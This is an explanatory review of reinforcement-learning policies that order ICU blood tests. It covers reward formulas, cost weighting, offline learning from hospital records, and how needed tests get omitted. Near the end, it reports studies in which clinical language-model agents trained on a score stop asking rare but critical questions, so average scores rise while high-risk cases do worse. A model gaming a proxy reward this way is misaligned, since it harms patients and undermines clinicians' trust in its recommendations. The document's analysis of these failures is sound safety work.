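# Safety and reliability of learned policies that order laboratory tests in intensive care

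## Blood tests in intensive care and how a policy learns to order them

A learned ordering policy is a rule, fitted to past hospital records, that takes a patient's record so far and outputs which laboratory tests to order next. Researchers have built such policies for intensive care units (ICUs), which treat patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing or may soon fail. ICU staff draw blood several times a day, and clinicians regard a large share of the tests as unnecessary. A policy is meant to drop those tests and keep the ones that treatment depends on. Three examples are a 2018 system from Princeton University and two systems from Toronto, dated 2019 and 2025. Their developers tested all three on stored records rather than on patients under treatment.

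### What an intensive care unit measures

Bedside sensors track an ICU patient's vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, without taking blood. Laboratory tests need a blood sample, and their results arrive more slowly. They include creatinine and urea, which rise when the kidneys fail; lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen; the white cell count, which can point to infection; haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells; and potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm when it is too high or too low.

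In *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018) found that vital signs were recorded about once an hour and laboratory tests two or three times a day. Their 6,060 patients had 964,804 heart-rate readings and 67,565 creatinine results. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026) used later records from Boston, in which the median time between results was seven to eight hours and lactate results appeared in only 3.58% of ICU hours.

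The number of blood tests per patient per day depends on what is counted. Cumber, Channon and Wong (2017), in *Blood tests in the intensive care unit*, counted 3.7 laboratory tests and 7.3 bedside-analyser tests per patient per day in Oxford. The systematic review *Routine Versus On-Demand Blood Sampling in Critically Ill Patients* gives a median of 18 for medical ICUs but rates that evidence as very uncertain. One draw can supply many tests, so counts of draws differ from counts of tests. Bodley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient harm associated with serial phlebotomy and blood waste*, found 3.5 draws per patient per day in a Toronto unit. A policy that removes one test from a panel saves the laboratory's charge for that test, but the patient may benefit little if the nurse still draws blood for the others.

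### Why clinicians order too much

Much of the excess comes from routine. Cheng and colleagues describe several clinicians ordering the same test for one patient, recurring orders that nobody reconsiders, and whole panels repeated to follow one or two values. In Oxford, nurses often requested a daily set with no input from a doctor. Sampling is also easy. *Intensive Care Unit & High Dependency Unit*, from New Zealand's health service, Te Whatu Ora, explains to patients that tubes already in an artery or vein give quick and painless access to blood. Caution also contributes. In *ExOSITO*, the more recent Toronto system, Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025) list a sense of responsibility, the mental ease of ruling a condition out, and pressure within medical hierarchies.

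Professional bodies have objected to routine testing for years. According to *Transition from routine arterial blood gas testing to indication-based testing*, the American critical care societies' first recommendation under Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value care, is to order tests in response to specific clinical questions rather than at regular intervals. Many units still routinely run hourly blood gas tests (which measure oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity) and daily panels regardless of the patient's condition, according to the protocol of a Swedish trial, *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH-ICU)*.

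Estimates of how much testing is excessive depend on who judges it and when. Mikhaeil, Day and Ilan (*Non-essential blood tests in the intensive care unit*, 2016) asked nine attending physicians at an Ontario hospital which tests each patient would need the next morning, then compared their answers with the tests the laboratory processed. The physicians had named 338 of the 694 processed tests (48.7%) as essential. The rest counted as redundant because the attending physician had not asked for them in advance. This measure therefore misclassifies any necessary test that a colleague added in the evening, as Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge.

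For the English audit *Are daily blood tests on the intensive care unit necessary?* (Hall, Ngu and colleagues, 2016), a panel of three ICU physicians looked back at tests from 101 patient-days in 20 patients and judged 46% of the tests unnecessary. *Laboratory routine in the ICU* covered 3,622 tests on 48 patients in a Brazilian unit and questioned the 48.8% that came back normal.

The three shares are similar, but they measure different things. The Brazilian measure is the weakest, because a normal potassium result can be the reason a team continues a drug. Predictability is closer to what redundancy should mean. *Predicting Abnormal Laboratory Blood Test Results in the Intensive Care Unit* (Valderrama, Niven and colleagues, 2022) cites hospital data in which creatinine, potassium and sodium had a more than 80% chance of being normal after three to five normal results in a row, so nearly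 one in five results could still be abnormal. A policy trained to avoid redundant tests learns whichever definition of redundancy its designers chose.

### What the excess costs, and what a missing test costs

Bodley and colleagues put the blood loss at 48.1 mL per patient per day. Of this, 33.1 mL went to the laboratory, and staff discarded the other 15 mL at the bedside when they drew from the lines. The odds of a red cell transfusion were 17% higher for every extra 5 mL lost per day. This association may not be causal, because sicker patients have more tests and also need more blood, and the analysis adjusted only for severity on the first day.

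The review *Interventions to prevent iatrogenic anemia* reports that as many as 90% of patients have anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, by their third day in intensive care. Cheng and colleagues imply that about 95% also needed a transfusion by then, which is hard to reconcile with Bodley's unit, where 28% of all admissions received one. According to *Anaemia secondary to critical illness*, when units draw only small volumes of blood, the fall in haemoglobin over the first three days does not depend on blood draws, though they may contribute significantly in stays longer than a week.

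*Small-Volume Blood Collection Tubes to Reduce Transfusions in Intensive Care* (2023), a randomised trial in 25 Canadian ICUs, provides the best experimental evidence on whether drawing less blood reduces transfusions. ICUs that switched to smaller tubes transfused 9% fewer units of red cells per patient (confidence interval from 21% fewer to 5% more). A secondary analysis that added patients from the early pandemic found a 12% reduction, which was barely statistically significant. Using smaller tubes is different from drawing blood less often, but these results are a reason not to promise that either would greatly reduce transfusions.

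Two other drawbacks of unnecessary testing, expense and false alarms, are less open to doubt. In Ontario, non-essential tests came to CAN$27.70 per patient per day in laboratory charges alone. Mamandipoor and colleagues point out that blood cells can burst or clump in a sample and produce an abnormal result when nothing new is wrong with the patient, which can lead to further tests or needless treatment. Hospitals have reduced testing without a learned policy by educating staff and limiting repeat orders.

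Testing too little is also risky. If potassium climbs overnight and nobody measures it, the first sign may be an abnormal heart rhythm. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* (Devis, Catry and colleagues, 2024) lists missed and delayed diagnosis among the harms of undertesting. The Ontario audit found undertesting as well as excess testing. The laboratory never processed 53 tests that the attending physicians had called essential, which is 14% or 16% of the essential tests, depending on the total used. Harmful omissions are harder for an auditor to find than unnecessary tests, because an unnecessary test leaves a value on the chart, while an omitted test leaves only a gap, and most gaps are harmless.

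### One patient over one day

The terms used to describe these systems are easiest to follow through a single case. This example uses an invented patient, a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia on her second day in intensive care.

Her *state* at 06:00 is everything about her that the policy can use at that moment. In the Princeton system it is a list of 21 numbers, including her heart rate and blood pressure, the last measured values of four laboratory tests, the hours since each of those tests, and a score for organ failure. A statistical model estimates some of these numbers for hours when nobody measured them.

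The *action* is the set of tests to order now. Four tests allow 16 different sets, and ten allow 1,024. To avoid comparing every set, Chang, Mai and Goldenberg (2019), in *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL*, built a program that chooses one measurement at a time. It adds the measurement with the highest estimated value to the list, estimates the values again, and continues until the option "stop" scores highest. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given the state.

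The *reward* is the number that training maximises, usually a measure of the information gained minus a penalty for testing. Suppose a result clearly different from the last one earns 3 points, an unchanged result earns nothing, and every test subtracts 1 point. The team measures the woman's lactate at 06:00 and it has not changed, so the reward is −1. At 10:00 her blood pressure drops and the team measures again. The lactate has doubled, so the reward is +2.

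*Cumulative value* adds up the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues use one-hour steps and a γ of 0.9. At 06:00, the discounted total for the woman's morning is −1 + 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 0.31. If the team had skipped the first test, the total would have been 1.31. Nobody knows at 06:00 how the morning will go, so the policy uses an expected value learned from similar patients. A reward 24 hours away counts for only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of its full value, so a penalty for harm that appeared the next morning would have little effect.

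### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest cumulative value. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games and losing most of them, but nobody can let an untrained program withhold tests from ICU patients to see what happens. These systems therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without trying any decisions on patients.

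The researchers cut each hospital stay into steps. A step consists of the state, the tests that clinicians ordered, the reward that followed, and the next state. Cheng and colleagues obtained about 500,000 steps from 3,636 admissions. From such steps a program estimates Q(s, a), the cumulative value of taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. In the basic form of the method, it adjusts its estimates again and again towards

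Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. Once the estimates settle, the policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Taking the maximum can introduce errors because it covers actions that clinicians rarely took for similar patients, so the program has to extrapolate. The recorded decisions are also not a random sample. The survey *Medical world models* (2026) describes clinical records in general as confounded by physician behaviour, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment.

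Ji and colleagues chose a simpler formulation, the contextual bandit, which has a state (the "context"), an action and an immediate reward, but no next state or discounting. Their policy uses the past 48 hours of patient data and a forecast of the next 24 to select a set of tests for the coming day from ten routine ones. They argue that a blood test does not directly affect the patient but informs a clinician, who may then treat, so a model that links the order directly to the patient's next state leaves out the clinician.

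Chang and colleagues look further ahead because a measurement taken now affects the accuracy of later predictions, and that reason still holds. The woman's 06:00 lactate scored −1, but without it the 10:00 value could not have been recognised as a sudden doubling. A one-step reward gives the earlier test no credit for this. Ji and colleagues concede that treating successive orders as independent is a strong assumption. It is easier to defend for a once-a-day panel than for hourly decisions.

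### The records behind the policies

The data for all three systems come from two hospitals. MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, hold de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III, which Cheng and colleagues and Chang and colleagues used, covers more than 58,000 hospital admissions. MIMIC-IV now covers more than 90,000 ICU admissions between 2008 and 2022. Ji and colleagues used 57,212 stays from an earlier release of MIMIC-IV and 32,216 from HiRID, a high-resolution dataset from an ICU in Switzerland. Researchers elsewhere can obtain all three datasets, which makes results easier to compare but also means that practices at two hospitals shape much of what the policies learn.

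Researchers then narrow the datasets further. Cheng and colleagues kept only adults with at least one reading of each of 20 vital signs and tests. Ji and colleagues dropped stays with fewer than five laboratory tests. Both filters remove lightly tested patients, who could show when few tests are enough. The data also contain no measure of how useful a result was to the clinician, as Ji and colleagues point out, so every system has to use a substitute.

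### From record to treatment

A policy's output is an early step in a longer process, and a failure at any step can keep a needed result from helping the patient.

| Link | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Monitors, laboratory and staff enter data | Values are missing, late or wrong |
| Recommendation | The policy turns the record into a list of tests | The reward favours the wrong tests, or the patient resembles few in the training data |
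| Order | A clinician or the software places the order | The clinician accepts a bad list or overrides a good one |
| Blood draw | A nurse takes the sample | The sample comes too late or not at all |
| Result | The laboratory reports a value | A damaged sample gives a false value |
| Clinician | Someone reads and interprets the value | Nobody reads it in time, or someone misjudges it |
| Treatment | The team acts | The right treatment starts late or never |

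Each result is added to the record that the policy uses for its next decision, so skipping a test in the morning leaves the patient's state slightly less certain in the afternoon. Most published measurements cover how many tests a policy would order and how much information those tests would provide. Cheng and colleagues went further and estimated how much earlier treatment might begin, but they too had to infer this from what happened under the clinicians' own orders.

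At the third link, a hospital chooses between automatic ordering and advice. With automatic ordering, the software's order goes ahead unless someone intervenes. With advice, the software shows a list and a clinician decides. Ji and colleagues call replacing clinical oversight a non-starter in intensive care, because clinicians hold legal and medical responsibility, and they say the earlier reinforcement learning systems aimed to replace it. This is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who describe their own output as recommendations. The same trained policy can be used either way, but who has to act to correct it differs. If an automatic system leaves out a lactate test, someone must think of the test unprompted and order it. An advisory system with the same gap shows its list to a clinician who is already deciding what to order, though the clinician still has to notice that the test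 is missing.

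## How information gain is weighed against the cost of a test

Whether a policy recommends a test such as lactate depends on how many points its designers award for the result and how many they deduct for ordering the test. Two early designs handled this differently. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues kept four scores separate and compared them only when a decision was needed. A year later, Chang and colleagues combined information gain and cost into one number. Their formula is simpler, so this section starts with it.

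### One number built on a forecast of death

Chang and colleagues worked in two stages. First they trained a neural network on the Boston records to estimate the probability that a patient would die within the next 24 hours. The network takes in 39 measurements that change over time and 38 fixed facts, such as age and existing illnesses. It ranks patients well: given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 95% of the time. Then they left the network as it was and used movements in its output as their measure of information. The reward for taking one measurement is

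r = g − λc

where c is the cost of the measurement, λ (lambda) is a constant that sets how heavily cost counts, and g is the information gain. To find g, the program compares the predicted probability of death before and after it adds the new measurement:

g = P(after) − P(before) if the patient died

g = P(before) − P(after) if the patient survived

The program is rewarded when a test result moves its forecast closer to the actual outcome. Chang and colleagues chose this over rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, because a wrong forecast can also become more certain. Using the forecast also provides a reward at every step. If the reward depended only on whether the patient died, the program would have to learn from a single signal at the end which of many measurements had mattered.

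Each gain is a difference between forecasts, so the gains from several tests taken together add up to the total change in the forecast, whatever order the program considers them in. Gains are discounted by a factor of 0.95 for every half hour of delay. A rise of 0.08 in predicted risk counts for 0.08 if a test reveals it now and about 0.043 if a test reveals it six hours from now, so finding it now counts for about 0.037 more.

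Chang and colleagues first tried the design on 5,000 simulated patients, using a forecasting rule they wrote by hand. Five of the ten signals were informative, each more than the last, and the other five were noise. In the example they show, the policy measured the two most informative signals at every step, added the other three informative ones when the patient turned critical, and ignored the noise. So the formula works as intended when the forecast is close to perfect, but no forecast that good is available for hospital records.

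### The same result in a patient who lives and a patient who dies

Suppose the new lactate value for the woman with pneumonia, whose lactate had doubled by 10:00, raises her predicted risk of death from 0.30 to 0.38. Every measurement has a cost of 1, so with λ at 0.01, the highest value that Chang and colleagues tried, the formula subtracts 0.01 for the test. If she later dies, the test's reward is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. If the team reads the result, treats her and saves her, the reward is −0.08 − 0.01 = −0.09, so the formula penalizes a test that gave a correct warning and led to successful treatment.

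| Result (invented) | Predicted risk of death | Reward if she dies | Reward if she survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate has doubled | 0.30 → 0.38 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Lactate is back to normal | 0.30 → 0.22 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Potassium is dangerously high | 0.30 → 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The potassium row is the most worrying for safety because a forecast of death may change least for the dangers that clinicians treat best. Clinicians can lower a high potassium quickly once they know about it. If they did so reliably in the past, few patients in the records died of it, and a network trained on those records would probably not raise its forecast much when potassium is high. The policy then earns no reward for ordering the test, and the test's cost is still deducted.

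Chang and colleagues knew that an intervention missing from the records may save a patient who would otherwise have died, which distorts the labels. They therefore trained the ordering policy only on the last 24 hours of patients who died, so the −0.09 for a successful warning follows from their formula but never arose in their experiment. When every patient in the training data dies, g is always P(after) − P(before). The policy then learns which measurements raise the predicted risk, and a reassuring result always counts against the test that produced it. Only about one in ten patients in their data died, so on a real unit the policy would mostly order tests for patients who survive, a group excluded from its training.

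### Four scores kept apart

Cheng and colleagues studied only four tests, all relevant to sepsis and kidney failure: white cell count, lactate, creatinine and urea. They computed four scores for each hour of a stay.

| Score | What ordering a test earns or costs |
|---|---|
| Patient state | 1 point if the estimated SOFA score, a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure, has risen by 2 or more since the previous hour |
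| Treatment onset | 1 point for each type of treatment on a short list that the patient receives in the next hour |
| Forecast change | The gap between the last measured value and the model's present estimate, divided by a scaling constant, minus a threshold, and never below 0 |
| Cost | exp(−Δ/6), where Δ is the number of hours since the last test of the same kind |

The listed treatments are antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. The cost of repeating a test is 0.85 after one hour, 0.37 after six, 0.14 after twelve and 0.02 after 24, so a test counts as wasteful if it has just been done. Over a full day, an hourly test costs about 20 points, a six-hourly test about 1.5 and a daily test 0.02. Going from one test a day to four multiplies the cost by 80, although it takes only four times as much blood. The same 6-hour decay constant applies to all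 four tests, even though lactate can change within an hour and creatinine usually takes much longer.

The program learns a separate long-run value for each score, so Q(s, a) becomes a list of four numbers instead of one. It then applies an idea from economics, Pareto dominance: an option is out if some other option beats it on every score. Cheng and colleagues dropped such options at each round of training. That usually leaves several candidates, because an action that looks best for information rarely looks best for cost. To reach a single decision, they ordered a test only if

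Q(order) + ε > Q(do not order)

held for all four scores, where ε is an allowance that can differ between scores.

The cost score needs some slack because ordering a test now nearly always costs more than not ordering it, so a strict comparison would block almost every order. Cheng and colleagues adjusted the slack until the total number of recommended orders roughly matched the number that clinicians had placed in the training data. Their system therefore also sets how much information justifies a test, and it bases that threshold on past clinicians' ordering, which is an odd source for a system meant to correct overtesting. The 44% cut they report in orders for white cell counts appeared after they had counted each unbroken run of recommendations as a single order.

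Unlike a weighted sum, the rule of Cheng and colleagues does not let a large gain on one score offset a small loss on another. If a lactate test scored well for information and for detecting organ failure, but very slightly worse than waiting on the treatment score, the policy would not order it. Cheng and colleagues chose this strict rule because one of their main aims was to reduce unnecessary orders. They also added a safeguard outside the reward. Whenever the policy recommends no order for 24 hours, the system suggests one anyway, in line with hospital protocols that require daily monitoring of key values.

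### What the scores leave out

A weakness of the forecast-change score is that its calculation does not use the new test result. Suppose the woman's last lactate was 2.0, the scaling constant is 1.8 and the threshold is 0.3. If the model estimates from her other signs that lactate is now 3.8, ordering the test earns 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 points. If the model estimates 2.2 but the true value has climbed to 6, ordering the test earns nothing. The policy therefore learns to order tests for changes the model already expects, such as a steady trend or a shift that also shows in the blood pressure, and gets no credit for a change that comes without warning.

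The forecasting model that Cheng and colleagues used also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, which would be a natural reason to order a test, but the reward uses only the point forecast. They evaluated the finished policy with a different definition of information gain from the one used in training. In the evaluation, it was the gap between the forecast and an estimate of the true value made in hindsight from all the data.

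This score values reassuring results slightly more than the method of Chang and colleagues does. It uses the size of the expected change and ignores its direction, so an expected recovery scores as high as an expected decline of the same size. But a result that confirms that the patient's condition is unchanged scores zero, even when a treatment decision depends on it.

In the two designs, only Cheng and colleagues' treatment score connects a test with something clinicians can do. Chang and colleagues left the question of which tests lead to the right treatment for future work. The treatment score makes only a loose connection, because any of the four tests earns the point if treatment follows within the hour, even a white cell count taken just before dialysis. Clinicians often send blood as part of starting a treatment they have already decided on, and the score does not distinguish these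 tests from ones whose results changed their minds. Decisions to hold back treatment, such as stopping an antibiotic, earn nothing, and neither does correcting potassium, because it is not on the list of treatments.

Cost is the crudest part of both designs. Chang and colleagues wrote that a domain expert should set the cost of each measurement to reflect money, difficulty or discomfort, but they gave all 39 measurements the same cost. A heart rate from a bedside monitor therefore counts as much as a lactate test that needs blood. The fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes was one of the four measurements that clinicians took most often in their data. In a ventilated patient, staff choose this setting, and reading it costs nothing. A high setting may help to predict death largely because it shows that clinicians are already worried. The 31% saving that Chang and colleagues report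 is in these equal units, so it does not show how much blood or money would be saved.

Neither reward separates the blood draw from the tests the laboratory runs on the sample. A more accurate reward would apply one penalty for the draw and a smaller one for each test. This would also encourage the policy to group tests into a single draw, as nurses already do.

### Why measuring everything did not score best

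Chang and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a policy that took all 39 measurements at every step did not have the highest estimated information gain. They suggest that the network may make mistakes on some measurements, so that adding them makes the forecast worse, or that some measurements may be so noisy or so rare in the data that they interfere with its predictions.

Both explanations attribute the problem to the forecaster. In theory, an ideal forecaster never does worse on average with more data, since it can ignore uninformative results. The way the gain was estimated may be a third cause. Chang and colleagues estimated each policy's gain with a second model fitted to old records. Clinicians presumably rarely took all 39 measurements in the same half hour, so the estimate for the policy that does is largely extrapolation.

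This matters for safety because the policy learns to maximise whatever the network produces. If the network misinterprets a test, the reward favours skipping it, which looks the same to an observer as skipping a redundant test. Chang and colleagues were also concerned that a policy could learn to choose measurements that suit the peculiarities of one network. They proposed training several networks and rewarding only measurements that help them as a group.

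### What λ decides

At a λ of 0.01, the penalty for one measurement equals one percentage point of predicted mortality. Chang and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01. Taking all 39 measurements once incurs a total penalty of 0.004 at the lowest value and 0.39 at the highest, which is more than almost any result could offset.

The effect is clearest for rare findings. Suppose a test has a one in twenty chance of showing something that would raise a dying patient's forecast by 0.10, so its expected gain is 0.005. The policy orders the test if λ is 0.001 but not if λ is 0.01. λ therefore determines how many tests a hospital accepts for each such finding, up to a hundred at the lower setting and up to ten at the higher one. Raising λ saves tests but misses more of these findings.

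Developers of intensive care systems have set such weights in several ways. *medDreamer* (2025), a system for treating sepsis and managing ventilation, weighs changes in organ failure and lactate using constants that clinicians fixed in advance. *DeepEN* (2025), which recommends tube feeding, tried six weights for short-term bodily signs against survival and kept 0.2, which gave the largest estimated fall in mortality.

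The *DeepEN* method for choosing a weight does not carry over to test ordering. The feeding system uses bodily signs to help the program find policies that improve survival, so the best weight can be chosen by comparing survival. No outcome can be used in the same way to weigh tests against information, because changing λ changes what counts as a good result. Choosing the λ with the highest total reward would be circular, since a smaller λ lowers the penalty for each test and so raises the score of any policy that orders tests. The smallest λ would always be chosen.

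Choosing the rate is therefore a value judgement, and a programmer has no special standing to make it. The choice belongs to those who answer for both kinds of error: the intensive care physicians who would miss a result, the nurses who draw the blood, the laboratory, and patients or their representatives. The developer's job is to show them what each setting would do. There is also no reason to use a single λ for a whole unit, since that averages over differences between patients. Each millilitre of blood matters more than usual for a patient who refuses transfusion, and a missed potassium result matters more for a patient on a drug that raises potassium.

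### One weight or a frontier of policies

Instead of fixing λ, researchers can train policies at many settings and compare them. Chang and colleagues trained 150 policies, varying λ and the technical settings of the network, and plotted each policy's cost against its estimated information gain. The useful policies lie on a frontier, where no other policy offers more gain at the same or lower cost. A committee can use the plot to discuss how many extra tests a day a given amount of information is worth. Clinicians can answer that question, whereas few could say whether λ should be 0.001 or 0.005.

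A frontier can also contain choices that no exchange rate would ever select. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a model asks questions, orders tests at listed prices and then commits to a diagnosis. One configuration of their system reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 a case, and the most thorough reached 85.5% at $7,184. Another reached 81.9% at $4,735, but no exchange rate between accuracy and cost would favor it over both of the others.

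If a hospital puts a fixed dollar value on each percentage point of accuracy, it should prefer the middle configuration to the cheap one only if a point is worth more than about $1,170, and to the expensive one only if a point is worth less than about $680. No value satisfies both conditions, so the middle option is never optimal under a reward with a single exchange rate, even though neither of the others beats it on both accuracy and cost. Tossing a coin for each patient between the cheap and expensive configurations would do slightly better on average than the middle one, at 82.7% accuracy for about $4,790, but few hospitals would want to decide at random how thoroughly to test a patient. Two points of accuracy amount to six cases out of 304, so the exact shape of this frontier may be due to chance, but the same problem arises wherever a frontier bends inwards like this.

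Some newer methods train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so users can change priorities without retraining. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) compared three such methods with three conventional ones on MIMIC-IV. The goals were survival and a short stay, and the conventional methods used fixed, equal weights. Bansal and Sharma argue that a policy trained for one set of preferences is too rigid for a unit whose priorities change. They report that the best flexible method, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), kept high estimated returns across the range of weights.

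The benchmark estimated performance in two ways from the same records, and the results disagreed about which method was better. When survival was the only goal, the first estimate was 0.913 for the transformer and 0.883 for the best conventional method, but the confidence interval around the transformer's figure was 0.621 wide. The second was 0.529 for the transformer and 0.574 for a conventional method. The case for letting users set the priorities is sound in principle, but these results do not establish that current methods produce good policies when survival is given the most weight, as it usually would be in intensive care. The benchmark also dealt with treatment, and a version for laboratory tests would have to learn from much sparser signals.

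### When the reward has one goal

A study of sedation suggests what can go wrong when a reward covers only a short-term goal. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two dosing policies on 47,144 ICU stays. One was trained only to reduce reported pain. The other was trained to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with a death counting ten times as much as the worst possible pain throughout a stay.

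They then measured how closely the doses clinicians had given agreed with each policy. More patients died when the doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Fewer died (−0.316) and reported pain was lower when the doses were closer to the policy with both goals. The two policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids.

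Romero-Hernández and Camara call these findings preliminary and note that they are associations. The pain-only policy tended to reproduce the doses typical of patients with more illnesses, so patients whose doses matched it tended to be sicker, and sicker patients die more often whatever the dose. The study therefore does not show that the pain-only policy would cause deaths. However, adding one term to the reward changed the recommendations most for the most fragile patients, even though both policies looked much like ordinary clinical practice on average.

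Information gain is a similar short-term goal. Even Chang and colleagues' reward, which centres on mortality, gives points for predicting a death but none for preventing it. Adding a penalty for death would be harder for tests than for opioids. A test affects survival only through the clinician who reads it, so the effect of skipping one test is very hard to separate from everything else that happens during a stay.

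### Language models that choose tests

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to choose diagnostic tests, mostly for patients outside intensive care. They also have to weigh information against cost, and some of their solutions fix faults in the earlier rewards.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, use a language model as a simulator. The model first estimates the probability p that the patient has a certain disease. For each available test it then invents several plausible results and estimates the new probability p′ after each one. The program scores every simulated result with a standard measure of how far a belief has moved, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

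D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The method averages D over the simulated results and picks the test with the highest average relative to its cost. A change in predicted probability from 0.30 to 0.38 scores 0.015, and a change from 0.30 to 0.22 scores 0.016, so reassuring results count about as much as alarming ones. The score doesn't depend on whether the patient later died, which avoids the problem of the rescued patient. However, it lacks Chang and colleagues' check against the truth, so a simulated result that moves the prediction in the wrong direction scores just as well as one that moves it in the right direction.

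Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also explain why they did not reward certainty. If a test result raises the estimated chance of a disease from 5% to 40%, the model is less certain than before, although the test has revealed something important. A measure of certainty would give that test a low score and could favour a useless one that leaves the estimate near zero. For a forecaster whose beliefs are fully consistent, this measure and the one they chose agree on average over all possible results. Language models' beliefs are not guaranteed to be consistent, so the choice of measure matters in practice.

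Cost remains the weak point of these methods. The formula of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues divides by the logarithm of the price, so a $10,000 test counts as only twice as costly as a $100 one. In their experiments they gave all tests the same cost, because realistic costs would have needed expert clinical input. *GraphDx* (2026), another diagnostic system, used American prices estimated by a language model that was told to act as a medical billing expert. Nori and colleagues took most of their prices from a large health system's published list, and they acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider invasiveness, discomfort and delay. Their cases included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often extra testing produces a false diagnosis. Dollar prices suit a choice between a scan and a biopsy, but they would make a potassium test look almost free in intensive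 care, where much of its burden is blood loss, nursing time and false alarms.

These systems also give conflicting evidence on whether measuring everything improves accuracy. For hepatitis C and diabetes, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues got higher accuracy from three well-chosen tests than from all the available data. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for four abdominal diseases. A model they trained on complete records reached a mean accuracy of 92.8%, against 81.3% for their system that chose its own tests. The difference fits Chang and colleagues' explanation. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used general models with no training on the task, so irrelevant results could mislead them, while the model trained on complete records had learned how to handle such results.

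Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained their system with and without a cost penalty. The penalty cut the average bill per patient from $1,428 to $1,296, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. They describe this as similar accuracy at a significantly lower cost. The effect on accuracy varied by disease. It rose from 81.4% to 83.6% for cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, but fell from 82.1% to 75.0% for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Some of this variation may be due to chance, but a committee that saw only the averages would approve the 9% saving without knowing that patients with one of the four diseases might bear most of the loss in accuracy.

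Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this effect in simulated cases, where they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions. Their language model was scored on its final decision, with a penalty of 0.03 for each finding it requested. They also tried adding a bonus for reducing uncertainty, weighted by λ. Because λ multiplies the information gained instead of the penalty, a higher λ means more questions. In a blood thinner dosing task, the model asked 1.24 questions per case at a λ of 0.03, 2.67 at 0.1 and 4.10 at 0.2. The ideal was about 2.8, so doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 took the model from close to the ideal to nearly 50% above it. A useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so the bonus starts to cover the penalty when λ passes roughly 0.09.

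In a task about renewing prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz took a model that had learned careful questioning from examples and trained it further on the final score alone. This cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. They saw the same pattern in a diagnostic task, where the average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285 and the high-risk score fell from 0.160 to 0.098.

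The evidence is limited to nine simulated high-risk cases, seven in the prescription task and two in the diagnostic task. But the mechanism follows from the reward, so no experiment is needed to show it. Suppose one patient in thirty is at high risk, and a question improves the outcome by 0.6 for that patient and for nobody else. Asking every patient adds 0.02 to the average score, but the reward deducts 0.03 for asking, so a policy that maximises this reward will stop asking the question.

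## How needed tests come to be omitted

Cheng and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by arguing that recommending laboratory tests carries "low risk", which lowers the barrier to trying such systems in ICUs with a clinician in the loop. There is a good case for this. A wrong recommendation to skip a potassium test does not act directly on the body as a wrong drug dose does, and a clinician can still order the test an hour later. Hospitals have also cut testing in other ways without visible harm. *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* cites a meta-analysis of staff education, feedback, decision support and changes to electronic ordering, which found no rise in deaths, illness or length of stay. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the policy ordered tests earlier than clinicians did before treatments such as dialysis, on average by 1.5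 hours for lactate and by more than four hours for the other three tests.

None of this evidence would reveal a rare but serious omission. If skipped tests raised a unit's mortality from 10.0% to 10.2%, a trial would need roughly 350,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The cardiology article recommends a more sensitive check than mortality, asking whether the omitted tests would have changed treatment. The lead times have a different weakness. For each treatment, Cheng and colleagues looked back 48 hours and took the earliest order in that window. A policy that ordered creatinine 40 hours before dialysis and never again would get credit for a 40-hour lead, although it left out the tests that would have shown the kidneys failing.

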